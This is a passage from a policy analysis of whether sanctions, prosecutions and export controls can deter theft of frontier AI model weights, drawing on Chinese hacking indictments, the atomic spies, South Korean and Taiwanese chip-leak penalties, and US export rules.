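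Companies on the export blacklist can keep growing. Zhipu sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year after it was blacklisted. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips blacklisted in December 2022, expects to start mass production at a third plant in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third chipmaking fab in Wuhan despite U.S. sanctions*. Both have lost access to American technology, but blocking sanctions could also cut them off from the foreign investors, customers or banks they still have.

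A threat also has to depend on what the company does. If Washington might sanction a company whether or not it steals, only the difference between the two risks discourages theft:

deterrent effect = (chance of sanctions if it steals − chance if it doesn't) × loss from sanctions

Suppose being put on the Entity List would cost a competitor $400 million and blocking sanctions would cost it another $300 million. Suppose also that if it steals a model, it has a 30% chance of receiving whichever of these penalties it isn't already under. The last column assumes a 20% chance of the same penalties even if it steals nothing.

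| Company's position | What it can still lose | Deterrent effect if honest companies are safe | Deterrent effect if they face a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under neither | $700 million | $210 million | $70 million |
| On the Entity List | $300 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Under both | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

With the $300 million gain used earlier, theft is profitable in every case. For a company under neither measure, it would stop being profitable if stealing raised the chance of sanctions by about 43 percentage points. An increase that large would be hard to achieve, but sanctions can take effect immediately, so delay weakens their deterrent effect much less than it weakens that of damages paid nine years later.

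The table also shows why Washington might hold some penalties back. If it saved blocking sanctions for companies that it had good evidence were using stolen weights, a company already on the Entity List would still risk losing its banks and foreign investors if it used them. Adding that company to more lists over chips, military ties or distillation would use up that threat before anyone had stolen a model.

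## Deterring state intelligence services

Cutting a company off from banks or chips hurts it because it needs both to do business. That penalty doesn't work on an intelligence officer who steals on orders, because the officer has no business to lose, and the officer's government won't extradite its own officers to the United States. Nobody has publicly documented a state service stealing a frontier model's weights, so the evidence comes from thefts of other things, including aircraft technology, medical research and the design of the atomic bomb.

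### Officers who stay at home

In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) counted 24 American criminal cases since 2014 over hacking or online influence operations with apparent links to a foreign state. The cases named 93 people, and police had arrested only 6% of them. The arrested hackers Hinck and Maurer describe were civilians, not serving officers, and were within reach of American or allied police.

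Investigators never identify most hackers. Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker* estimated that under 1% of reported computer crimes lead to an arrest, though that figure is several years old and covers all computer crime.

In the earlier example, a state hacker who never travels had a 1% chance of arrest once identified, and only a 0.1% chance of punishment overall. With a 20-year sentence, the expected penalty is 0.1% of 20 years, or about a week in prison. Raising the sentence to 40 years adds another week. A contractor who travels might face closer to the 6% arrest rate, which makes the expected penalty about six weeks with a 20-year sentence. An extra week gives an officer little reason to refuse an order when refusing could end their career or worse.

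Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, pointed out in 2014 that American courts disagreed about when people acting for a foreign state can claim immunity from prosecution. He also thought it would be very hard to prove charges against them at trial without revealing how the United States spies on their government.

The officer usually doesn't decide whether to steal. Suppose a government values a stolen model at $500 million and sees a 30% chance that the United States will publicly blame it. The theft is worthwhile unless the government expects the American response to cost it more than about $1.7 billion. One officer's prison sentence adds very little to that cost, but sanctions on a leading company might add much more.

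### The 2014 charges and the 2015 pledge

The best-known attempt to deter a state with criminal charges began on 19 May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies for trade secrets. These were its first hacking charges against officials of a foreign state. The victims included U.S. Steel, which was fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers in 2010. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* (2014), one officer sent the company's employees deceptive emails shortly before a ruling was due, and some of the emails installed malware. Three days later, another officer stole a list of the company's computers.

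Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. None of the five officers has stood trial.

A month later, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find valuable files about the C-17 cargo plane and the F-35 fighter. Unlike the officers, Su was a defendant the United States could put in prison. His arrest got less publicity than the charges against them, but Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials considered it more significant.

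In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for cyber-theft, and by September his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 25 September, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft ..." to give its companies a commercial advantage.

The pledge wasn't legally binding and didn't cover spying for national security. A government that stole model weights for its military could therefore claim to have kept such a promise, even if its companies later benefited. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes the same difficulty with navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses.

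FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 262 break-ins carried out since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on American networks. Break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

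The blog emptywheel objected that the numbers for the last few months on FireEye's chart might rise later, because companies often call in investigators months or years after a break-in. This delay is a less convincing explanation for a decline that started two years before the report came out. FireEye's data also depended partly on who its customers were, so the company could have missed hackers who moved on to other victims.

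### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began around the time of the May charges and Su's arrest, which fits reasonably well with American pressure as the cause. NDTV reported that FireEye's Kevin Mandia also credited the threat of sanctions. That threat came too late to have started the decline, but it could explain why intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

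Events inside China also fit the timing of the decline. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control, and since early 2013 had been cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some hackers had apparently been stealing on the side, so the crackdown could have reduced the theft even if Beijing didn't care about American charges. The formal reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline.

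Alternatively, the hackers may have become harder to detect. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) thought that better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelancers were more likely explanations than the pledge. Exposing hackers can lead them to hide better. FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a published report exposed one of them, and some of the new ones had features to avoid detection.

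In late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers began reporting that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was rising again. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the ministry with a twelve-year campaign that included break-ins at companies that run other companies' computer systems. American officials used the charges to formally accuse China of breaking the pledge, and twelve allied governments publicly condemned its behaviour.

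The Trump administration had considered adding financial sanctions, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks, according to reporting that Goldsmith and Williams cite. A Chinese official could have concluded that the threat behind the 2015 pledge was much weaker when the United States wanted something else from China.

The resumption doesn't show why the intrusions had fallen. China might have stopped fearing the American response, its hackers might have finished reorganising, or investigators might have begun to detect better-hidden operations. American pressure probably helped produce the pledge, which came soon after the sanctions threat. But the length of a possible prison sentence can't have contributed much, because the five officers were never likely to serve one. Congress had also raised the maximum fines for economic espionage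 in January 2013, but FireEye saw no lasting decline in intrusions until more than a year later.

### Signals or theatre

Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure". In their view, embarrassment and travel restrictions matter little compared with the billions of dollars that China gains from the theft. They also argue that naming thieves without punishing them shows American weakness and encourages other countries to steal. In 2020, after prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with stealing the personal data of nearly 150 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, Williams wrote for Brookings that the charges alone were "hopelessly anemic".

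John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division in the early years of the policy, has replied that relying on criminal charges alone "was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). Prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or judge that they have enough evidence, and be ready to prove the case at trial. That can make an indictment more convincing to allies than an anonymous official's accusation, and easier to use as grounds for joint sanctions.

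Charges can also disrupt the work of the people they name. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that security researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. The company disbanded a month later, though its hackers could presumably find other work. After governments named several Russian military intelligence officers in October 2018, outside investigators used the names to find 305 car registrations that may have belonged to other operatives. An intelligence service can replace an exposed hacking tool fairly quickly, but it would find it much harder to give hundreds of officers new identities.

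The two sides disagree less about deterrence than their language suggests. Hinck and Maurer, like Goldsmith and Williams, concluded that charges didn't seem to hurt states enough to make them stop. Hinck and Maurer think the smaller effects are still worth having, while Goldsmith and Williams think an accusation without a penalty may do more harm than good. Goldsmith and Williams are persuasive about how much charges hurt states, but they don't identify a country that stole more because it had seen an indictment lead to no punishment.

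Friedman (2026), a former Treasury official and federal prosecutor, argues in *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* for combining charges with sanctions, but concedes that the two together don't necessarily stop a state from hacking. The Treasury has often left sanctions out of Chinese cases, including the Equifax theft and a 2020 case in which prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of targeting research on COVID-19 vaccines.

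In recent cases, the US government has more consistently paired charges with sanctions. In December 2024 it charged an employee of the Chinese security company Sichuan Silence with breaking into firewalls around the world, and sanctioned both the employee and the company the same day. In March 2025 it charged a group of Chinese contract hackers and two police officers, and sanctioned one of the hackers, who was also a data broker in Shanghai.

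An order that President Biden signed in January 2025 may matter more for weights. According to Friedman, it broadened the Treasury's power to sanction anyone who knowingly uses hacked data for commercial gain. If a state service stole weights and passed them to an AI company, the Treasury could sanction the company, which probably has more to lose abroad than the officers who broke in. The power would be much less useful if the service kept the weights for its own hackers.

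### What it took to catch Xu Yanjun

Intelligence officers generally don't face trial. The main exception is Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. Xu sought jet engine technology rather than model weights, specifically a composite fan that only GE Aviation knew how to make. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how the FBI caught him.

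In 2017 a GE engineer from Cincinnati accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university and met Xu there. After the trip, the FBI took over the correspondence and posed as the engineer. With GE's help, it sent Xu a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and discussed meeting during a business trip to Europe. On 1 April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium with cash and photographs of the engineer, and Belgian police arrested him.

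Belgium extradited Xu that October. A jury convicted him of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Because Xu was a government officer, prosecutors had much less trouble proving the link to China than they later did with Linwei Ding.

The case depended on the FBI learning of Xu's approach early, on months of help from GE, on a friendly country willing to arrest him and, above all, on Xu leaving China. The FBI has no such opportunity with a hacker who copies files from Shanghai, but an officer who needs an insider may want to meet in person. Tight security around weights could therefore make prosecution a little more useful by forcing state services to rely on insiders.

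Even when an officer travels, police need charges already in place. In the same month as Xu's arrest, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog in the Netherlands. They expelled the officers, who carried diplomatic passports. Hinck and Maurer think the lack of sealed American charges was probably why the Dutch didn't extradite them.

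Xu served less than seven years of his sentence. On 22 November 2024, President Biden granted clemency to him and two other Chinese prisoners as part of an exchange for three Americans imprisoned in China, according to *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024). One of the other two was Ji Chaoqun, whom Xu had directed as an agent in Chicago. A 40-year sentence would probably not have kept Xu in prison longer, because his release depended on what the two governments were willing to trade. Such exchanges also give a government a reason to detain foreigners when it wants an officer back.

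### Contractors and recruits

State services depend on many people who are less protected than their officers. China uses a large network of private companies whose hackers break into whatever they can, sell some of what they find to the government and offer the rest to other buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. These contractors work for profit, so they resemble the thief in Becker's model more than officers do. One could steal weights without a specific order and then look for a customer.

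In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged contractor (no apparent relation to Xu Yanjun), as he got off a plane from China in Milan, according to *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). Prosecutors say he stole COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 on the orders of Chinese intelligence officers, and later joined a campaign that compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

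Italy extradited him in April 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and says the police detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). His co-defendant is still at large.

Prosecutors announced the charges only after the arrest. Other contractors can't easily tell whether they are named in a sealed warrant, so they run some risk of arrest on any trip to a country that extradites to the United States. That risk might deter a young programmer who wants to travel or work abroad. It will matter less to someone content to stay in China, and a longer sentence would do little to change that.

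Recruits inside the United States face a much greater risk. On 30 October 2026, a judge sentenced Liren Lai and Yuance Chen to 30 months each for working as agents of the Ministry of State Security, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026). They had helped arrange a $10,000 payment in a locker in California and gathered information about military personnel the ministry might recruit.

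Less than a month later, an Army sergeant admitted conspiring to collect classified defence information for recipients connected to China (Miller, 2026, *Active-duty Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked intelligence case*). Neither case involved AI. The two cases show that China can still find recruits despite sentences as long as the 200 months Jinchao Wei received, but not how many people have refused to work for it.

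In April 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described Xu Zewei's extradition as a rare success amid a marked increase in Chinese hacking against American targets. The reported increase could partly reflect better detection, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that twelve years of charges have deterred the Chinese government.

### The atomic spies

The theft of atomic secrets during the Second World War is a useful test of whether much harsher punishment deters state espionage. As with state theft of model weights, the spies copied information that its owner couldn't get back, and they gave it to a powerful state that could use it within its own borders.

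Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, supplied cruder sketches through a network run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, independently passed on information about the same bomb.

| Spy | Main transfer of bomb secrets | Sentence | Outcome |
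|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1945 | 14 years, in March 1950 | Left prison in 1959 and moved to East Germany |
| David Greenglass | 1945 | 15 years, in April 1951 | Left prison in 1960 |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | 1945, through Greenglass | Death, in April 1951 | Died in the electric chair in June 1953 |
| Theodore Hall | 1944–45 | None | Never faced charges |

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949, five months before British police arrested Fuchs. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage had saved Soviet scientists one or two years. The Soviet Union had already gained that time before a court sentenced anyone. A stolen frontier model could lose its lead over free models even sooner.

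Fuchs received the longest sentence that British law allowed for passing secrets to an ally, which the Soviet Union had been when he began spying. A longer maximum might not have stopped him, because he spied out of communist conviction. Hall escaped prosecution largely because the evidence against him came from secret Soviet telegrams, and the US government didn't want to reveal in court that its codebreakers had read them. Prosecutors could face the same problem if their best evidence of a state's weight theft came from spying on that state.

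Soviet recruitment did change, but the biggest disruption came before the heavy sentences. In late 1945, more than four years before Fuchs went to prison, Soviet intelligence broke off contact with many of its American agents. One of its couriers, Elizabeth Bentley, had gone to the FBI, and fear of exposure led it to shut down networks. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev describe this retreat in detail from KGB records.

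Over the next decade, the Soviet Union found it much harder to recruit American communists. The executions may have contributed, but the government was also screening employees for loyalty, the FBI was watching the Communist Party closely, and many members were losing faith in it. In 1954 Congress extended the death penalty to espionage in peacetime. Soviet intelligence still found Americans who would spy for money. John Walker, a Navy officer, began selling it codes in 1967, and Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling it secrets in 1985.

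Harsh penalties were more useful after an arrest, because they gave suspects a reason to cooperate. Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold, whose confession led to Greenglass. Greenglass then testified against the Rosenbergs, and prosecutors never charged his wife, who had also helped the network. Prosecutors hoped the threat of execution would make Julius Rosenberg talk too, but he died without naming anyone.

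## What happened when South Korea and Taiwan raised penalties

South Korea and Taiwan come closest to a real test of heavier penalties. Foreign competitors badly want their chip technology, and both countries have increased the punishment for taking it abroad. The thefts involved manufacturing processes and documents rather than model weights, but most of the known thieves were insiders who intended to supply a foreign employer or customer, and an insider could take weights from a laboratory in the same way.

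### South Korea's penalties

South Korea's main law on the subject, a 2006 act to protect industrial technology, punishes leaks of "national core technology" most heavily. The government gives that label to technology whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security and the economy, such as advanced memory-chip processes.

| In force | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The maximum for leaking industrial technology abroad rises from 10 to 15 years in prison |
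| February 2020 | Leaking national core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison, and courts can triple the damages |
| July 2024 | Sentencing guidelines allow up to 18 years for leaking national core technology abroad, and up to 15 years instead of 9 for other industrial technology |
| July 2025 | The maximum fine for national core technology rises from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.8 million), and courts can award five times the damages |
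| September 2026 | Passing state secrets to any foreign country, not only an enemy, becomes espionage, with 3 to 30 years in prison |

The 2025 amendment also made cases easier to prove, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). Prosecutors now have to prove only that the leaker knew the technology would be used abroad, rather than that this was the leaker's purpose.

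The espionage law has the longest sentences but may rarely apply. According to *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026), prosecutors must show that the information was a state secret and that the accused was dealing with a foreign country or an equivalent organisation. National core technology isn't automatically a state secret, and the law doesn't expressly cover private foreign companies. An engineer who took a chip process to a private Chinese company might therefore not face the 30-year maximum, for much the same reason Linwei Ding escaped the heavier American charge.

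### Who went to prison

South Korea's three-year minimum sentence, introduced in 2020, did not guarantee prison time, because judges there can suspend sentences of three years or less.

Most defendants avoided prison. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group that wanted tougher sentencing, looked at the 33 cases that trial courts decided under the technology law in 2021. Twenty ended in acquittal, nine in a suspended sentence, two in a fine and two in prison, so 15% of the 13 convictions led to prison. Prosecutors' figures for a broader set of technology-leak cases are similar. Of the 445 cases decided between 2019 and 2022, 47 (10.6%) ended in prison.

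The average sentence for leaking trade secrets abroad was about 15 months in 2022. A defendant with a 10.6% chance of serving 15 months faces an expected prison term of about seven weeks. Sending twice as many defendants to prison would double the expected term.

Under the 2024 guidelines, a clean record is no longer a main reason to suspend a sentence. Most engineers who steal from their employer have clean records, so this change may matter more than the 18-year maximum.

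### The Samsung manager and CXMT

In the leading case, a former Samsung manager named Kim joined the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016 and gave it Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. Prosecutors charged him in January 2024, and a trial court sentenced him to seven years. An appeal court cut the sentence to six years because he had cooperated, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025).

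The Supreme Court then sent the case back, probably in the ruling described in Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026), which held that each exchange of secrets between accomplices is a separate crime. In April 2026 Kim received six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won, about $150,000 (한, 2026, *"삼성 반도체 기술이 중국으로"…산업기술 해외 유출 107건*).

This is one of the heaviest sentences for a South Korean technology leak, and the new penalties contributed little to it. Kim moved to CXMT before the 2020 minimum existed, and prosecutors charged him before the 2024 guidelines took effect. South Korean judges, like American ones, could already punish a serious theft much more heavily than they usually did.

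It also took almost eight years to charge him, and by then CXMT was mass-producing DRAM. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer Samsung process that allegedly went to the same company. They said one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

### Two counts of the same crime

South Korea's intelligence service and police both publish figures for technology leaks to other countries. The intelligence service's figures since 2021 come from 한, and the police figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Asia Economy's *Police Record 'Highest Ever Arrests' for Overseas Technology Leaks* and 비즈한국's *The Culprit is an Insider*.

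| Year | Overseas leaks found by the intelligence service | Overseas leaks found by police |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | |
| 2019 | 14 | |
| 2020 | 17 | |
| 2021 | 22 | 9 |
| 2022 | 20 | 12 |
| 2023 | 23 | 22 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | 19 | 33 |

There is no sign of a large drop after any of the increases. The intelligence service found 17 leaks a year in 2018 and 2019 and about 21 a year from 2021 to 2025. Lee's *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'* reports that police handled 618 leaks of all kinds in the five years to 2020, about 12% of them overseas. That is roughly 15 overseas cases a year, compared with about 21 a year since. 서울신문's *中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026) notes that about 20 leaks a year continued despite the tougher punishments.

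Over the same five years, the two agencies found almost the same number of overseas leaks, 107 and 103, but the intelligence service's yearly count stayed roughly flat while the police count almost quadrupled. The number of thefts can't have done both, so much of the change must come from how each agency finds and counts cases. These figures therefore don't show that the penalties failed.

The police have been looking harder for leaks. *Technology Leaks to China and the US Increase*, by Jang and Gong, reports that they ran a six-month crackdown in 2021 and arrested 317 people for technology leaks between February and October 2022. They began a 100-day crackdown in July 2025, the same week the higher fines took effect. Police found eight overseas leaks in the first half of that year and a record 33 over the full year.

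The 2026 figures will be no easier to interpret, because South Korea has been expanding enforcement. Its intellectual property ministry has increased its technology police from 27 officers to 61 (양, 2026, *김용선 지식재산처장 “전문 수사로 기술유출 '골든타임' 반드시 지켜낼 것*). The national police have added 79 specialist staff (조, 2026, *기술유출 범죄 45%↑...경찰, 전담 대응인력 79명 확충*) and plan bigger rewards for informants (나, 2026, *경찰, '산학연 기술 유출' 수사 강화…신고 활성화 추진*). In October the ministry's officers announced their first prosecution of detained suspects in an overseas leak. The suspects are company staff accused of taking chip-inspection technology (이데일리, 2026, *반도체 검사 핵심기술, 해외 빼돌린 임직원들 검거*).

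Suppose there are 100 thefts a year and the authorities detect 20% of them, or 20 cases. If heavier penalties cut thefts to 70 while extra investigators raise detection to 33%, the number of detected cases rises to 23, so the statistics look slightly worse even though the penalties deterred 30 thefts.

The reward for stealing has also grown. American export controls since 2022 have made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to buy advanced equipment, which makes experienced engineers more valuable to them. In September 2026 Samsung was heading for a record quarterly profit, with its margin on DRAM expected to exceed 80%, according to The Korea Herald. Theft could therefore increase even if the penalties deterred many people, since it might have increased more without the penalties.

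Neither country has a control group, such as a similar industry where the old penalties still applied. The nearest substitute is to compare overseas leaks with domestic ones, which carry lighter sentences. Between 2024 and 2025, police cases of overseas leaks rose by 22%, while domestic cases rose by 52%. Cases involving national core technology, which carry the heaviest sentences, fell from 11 to at most eight.

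Those figures are the best evidence in the South Korean record that penalties deter, but they are weak evidence. The 2024 guidelines also raised sentences for domestic leaks. Over the previous three years, overseas cases had tripled while domestic ones rose by only a fifth. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 11 and eight more than half the time. Investigators may also take years to discover a theft, so many of the cases they found in 2025 probably began under the older penalties.

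### Taiwan's new offence

In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature added economic espionage to the National Security Act. The new crime covers trade secrets in "national core key technologies". Taking them for a foreign country, China, or an organisation that either controls carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, about $3 million. Taking them to use them outside Taiwan carries 3 to 10 years, even if no government is involved.

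Prosecutors in a case like Ding's could have used that lesser charge without proving any link to the Chinese state. Taiwan's ordinary trade-secret law already punished theft for use abroad with one to ten years in prison, so for a thief working for a private company, the new law raised only the minimum sentence.

### The TSMC case

The first prosecution under these provisions involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment company. He wanted to help his new employer sell equipment for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

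According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), from August 2023 Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked old colleagues, including Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with the accounts of unsuspecting colleagues, photographed secret material, including details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and sent it to Chen Li-ming.

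Photographing a screen doesn't create a copied file for security software to detect, but opening the document leaves a record. TSMC said its routine monitoring had found unusual activity. The company went to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the first photographs.

The case went from first charges to final judgment in under a year. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko, and sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years respectively. They later charged Chen Wei-chieh. On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Wu and Ko didn't appeal, and on 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a ten-month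 suspended sentence (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

The whole process took about a year from TSMC's report to the final judgment, much less time than Ding's case.

In December 2025 prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and asked for a fine of NT$120 million, about $4 million. Under Taiwan's law an employer can be fined for a worker's theft unless the employer did its best to prevent it, and prosecutors said the subsidiary had given its staff only general warnings. Tokyo Electron, which dismissed Chen Li-ming, said it had found no sign that the information had reached anyone outside the company. The fine is trivial for a group that sells more than $15 billion of equipment a year, and losing TSMC's trust could cost it far more. But the rule gives companies a reason to check what new recruits bring with them, which is useful when the recruits' old employers can't check.

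The new offence didn't stop these engineers. Chen Li-ming began 15 months after the legislature passed it. He had some reason not to take it seriously, because the government didn't publish its list of protected technologies until December 2023. Chen Wei-chieh started five months after the list came out. However, no court had yet convicted anyone of the new crime when either man began.

Engineers in Taiwan now know that the threat of punishment is real. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The charges came after the April sentences, but the alleged copying could easily have happened earlier. Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence could affect only decisions about theft made after April 2026, and prosecutors may not find thefts committed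 since then for several years.

### Severity on paper and in court

South Korea's recent sentences are much shorter than the maximums. A former Samsung Display employee who took core technology to China got five years (Financial News, *Former Samsung Display Employee Sentenced for Diverting National Core Technology to China*, 2025). A former Samsung Biologics employee who leaked 3,700 documents got three years (Financial News, *Samsung Bio 'National Core Technology Leak' Former Employee Sentenced to 3 Years*, 2025). Newspapers are more likely to report prison terms than suspended sentences, so the typical outcome is probably even milder.

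In August 2026 an appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who took chip secrets to get a job at a Huawei subsidiary. According to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026), the court wanted to stop people from stealing company technology so easily. Prosecutors filed the charges in 2025, after the new guidelines took effect, yet the sentence was only a few months longer than the 2022 average.

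*South Koreans back tougher penalties for technology leak cases* (Chen, 2026) reports that a survey for an employers' federation found overwhelming support among South Koreans for even stronger punishment. Experience so far suggests that raising the maximum penalty again would achieve less than making prison a normal result of conviction.

Taiwan sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison four years after passing a new statute, so a government that wants long sentences for technology theft can get them. Chen's sentence is about ten times as long as Ding's. But with a 5% chance of conviction, even ten years in prison wouldn't outweigh the $2 million bribe in the earlier example.

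## Criminal liability for sending weights abroad

Taiwan can punish someone for taking protected technology out of the country even if no foreign government is involved. The nearest American equivalent is export-control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a link to a foreign government, as they failed to do against Linwei Ding. But exporting something without a licence is a crime only if a licence was required, and the Commerce Department's list of controlled items no longer has a category for model weights.

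### The elements of the crime

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department can also require a licence for almost anything sent to particular recipients. To convict someone of exporting weights illegally, prosecutors would have to prove that the weights needed a licence and that the accused wilfully exported them without one.

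Exporting includes sending files to a server in another country. It also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. Ding had a green card, so Google wouldn't have exported controlled files by showing them to him, but he would have exported them by sending them to China.

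Wilfulness generally means that the accused knew their conduct was unlawful, even if they did not know which regulation it broke. An exporter who misreads a technical rule has therefore not committed a crime. False labels and shell companies are good evidence of wilfulness because honest exporters rarely need them.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a person can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and may have to forfeit the proceeds. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximums. The section also forbids buying, storing, using or financing an item while knowing it was exported illegally, which could apply to a competitor that runs stolen weights.

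| | Illegal export | Trade-secret theft, § 1832 | Economic espionage, § 1831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the weights be a valuable secret that the owner protected? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the thief intend to benefit someone else economically? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the thief intend or know that a foreign government or its agents will benefit? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the weights need an export licence? | Yes | No | No |
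| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 10 years | 15 years |

An export charge could therefore succeed where a developer had guarded its weights too carelessly for them to qualify as a trade secret.

### A category that Commerce never enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Category 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach the threshold.

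The rule required a licence for exports to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users. Commerce would normally refuse licences for China, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains.

Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A press release can't repeal a regulation, though many people took this one as the end of the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

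For 18 months the United States had an export control on weights that it had promised not to enforce. Repealing a rule doesn't normally excuse earlier violations, so prosecutors could in theory charge an engineer who sent a large closed model abroad during that time. But the engineer could cite the government's announcement as a reason to think no licence was necessary, so prosecutors would probably prefer the trade-secret charge.

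### The order to Anthropic

While that category was still officially in force but unused, Commerce applied export controls to two models by letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

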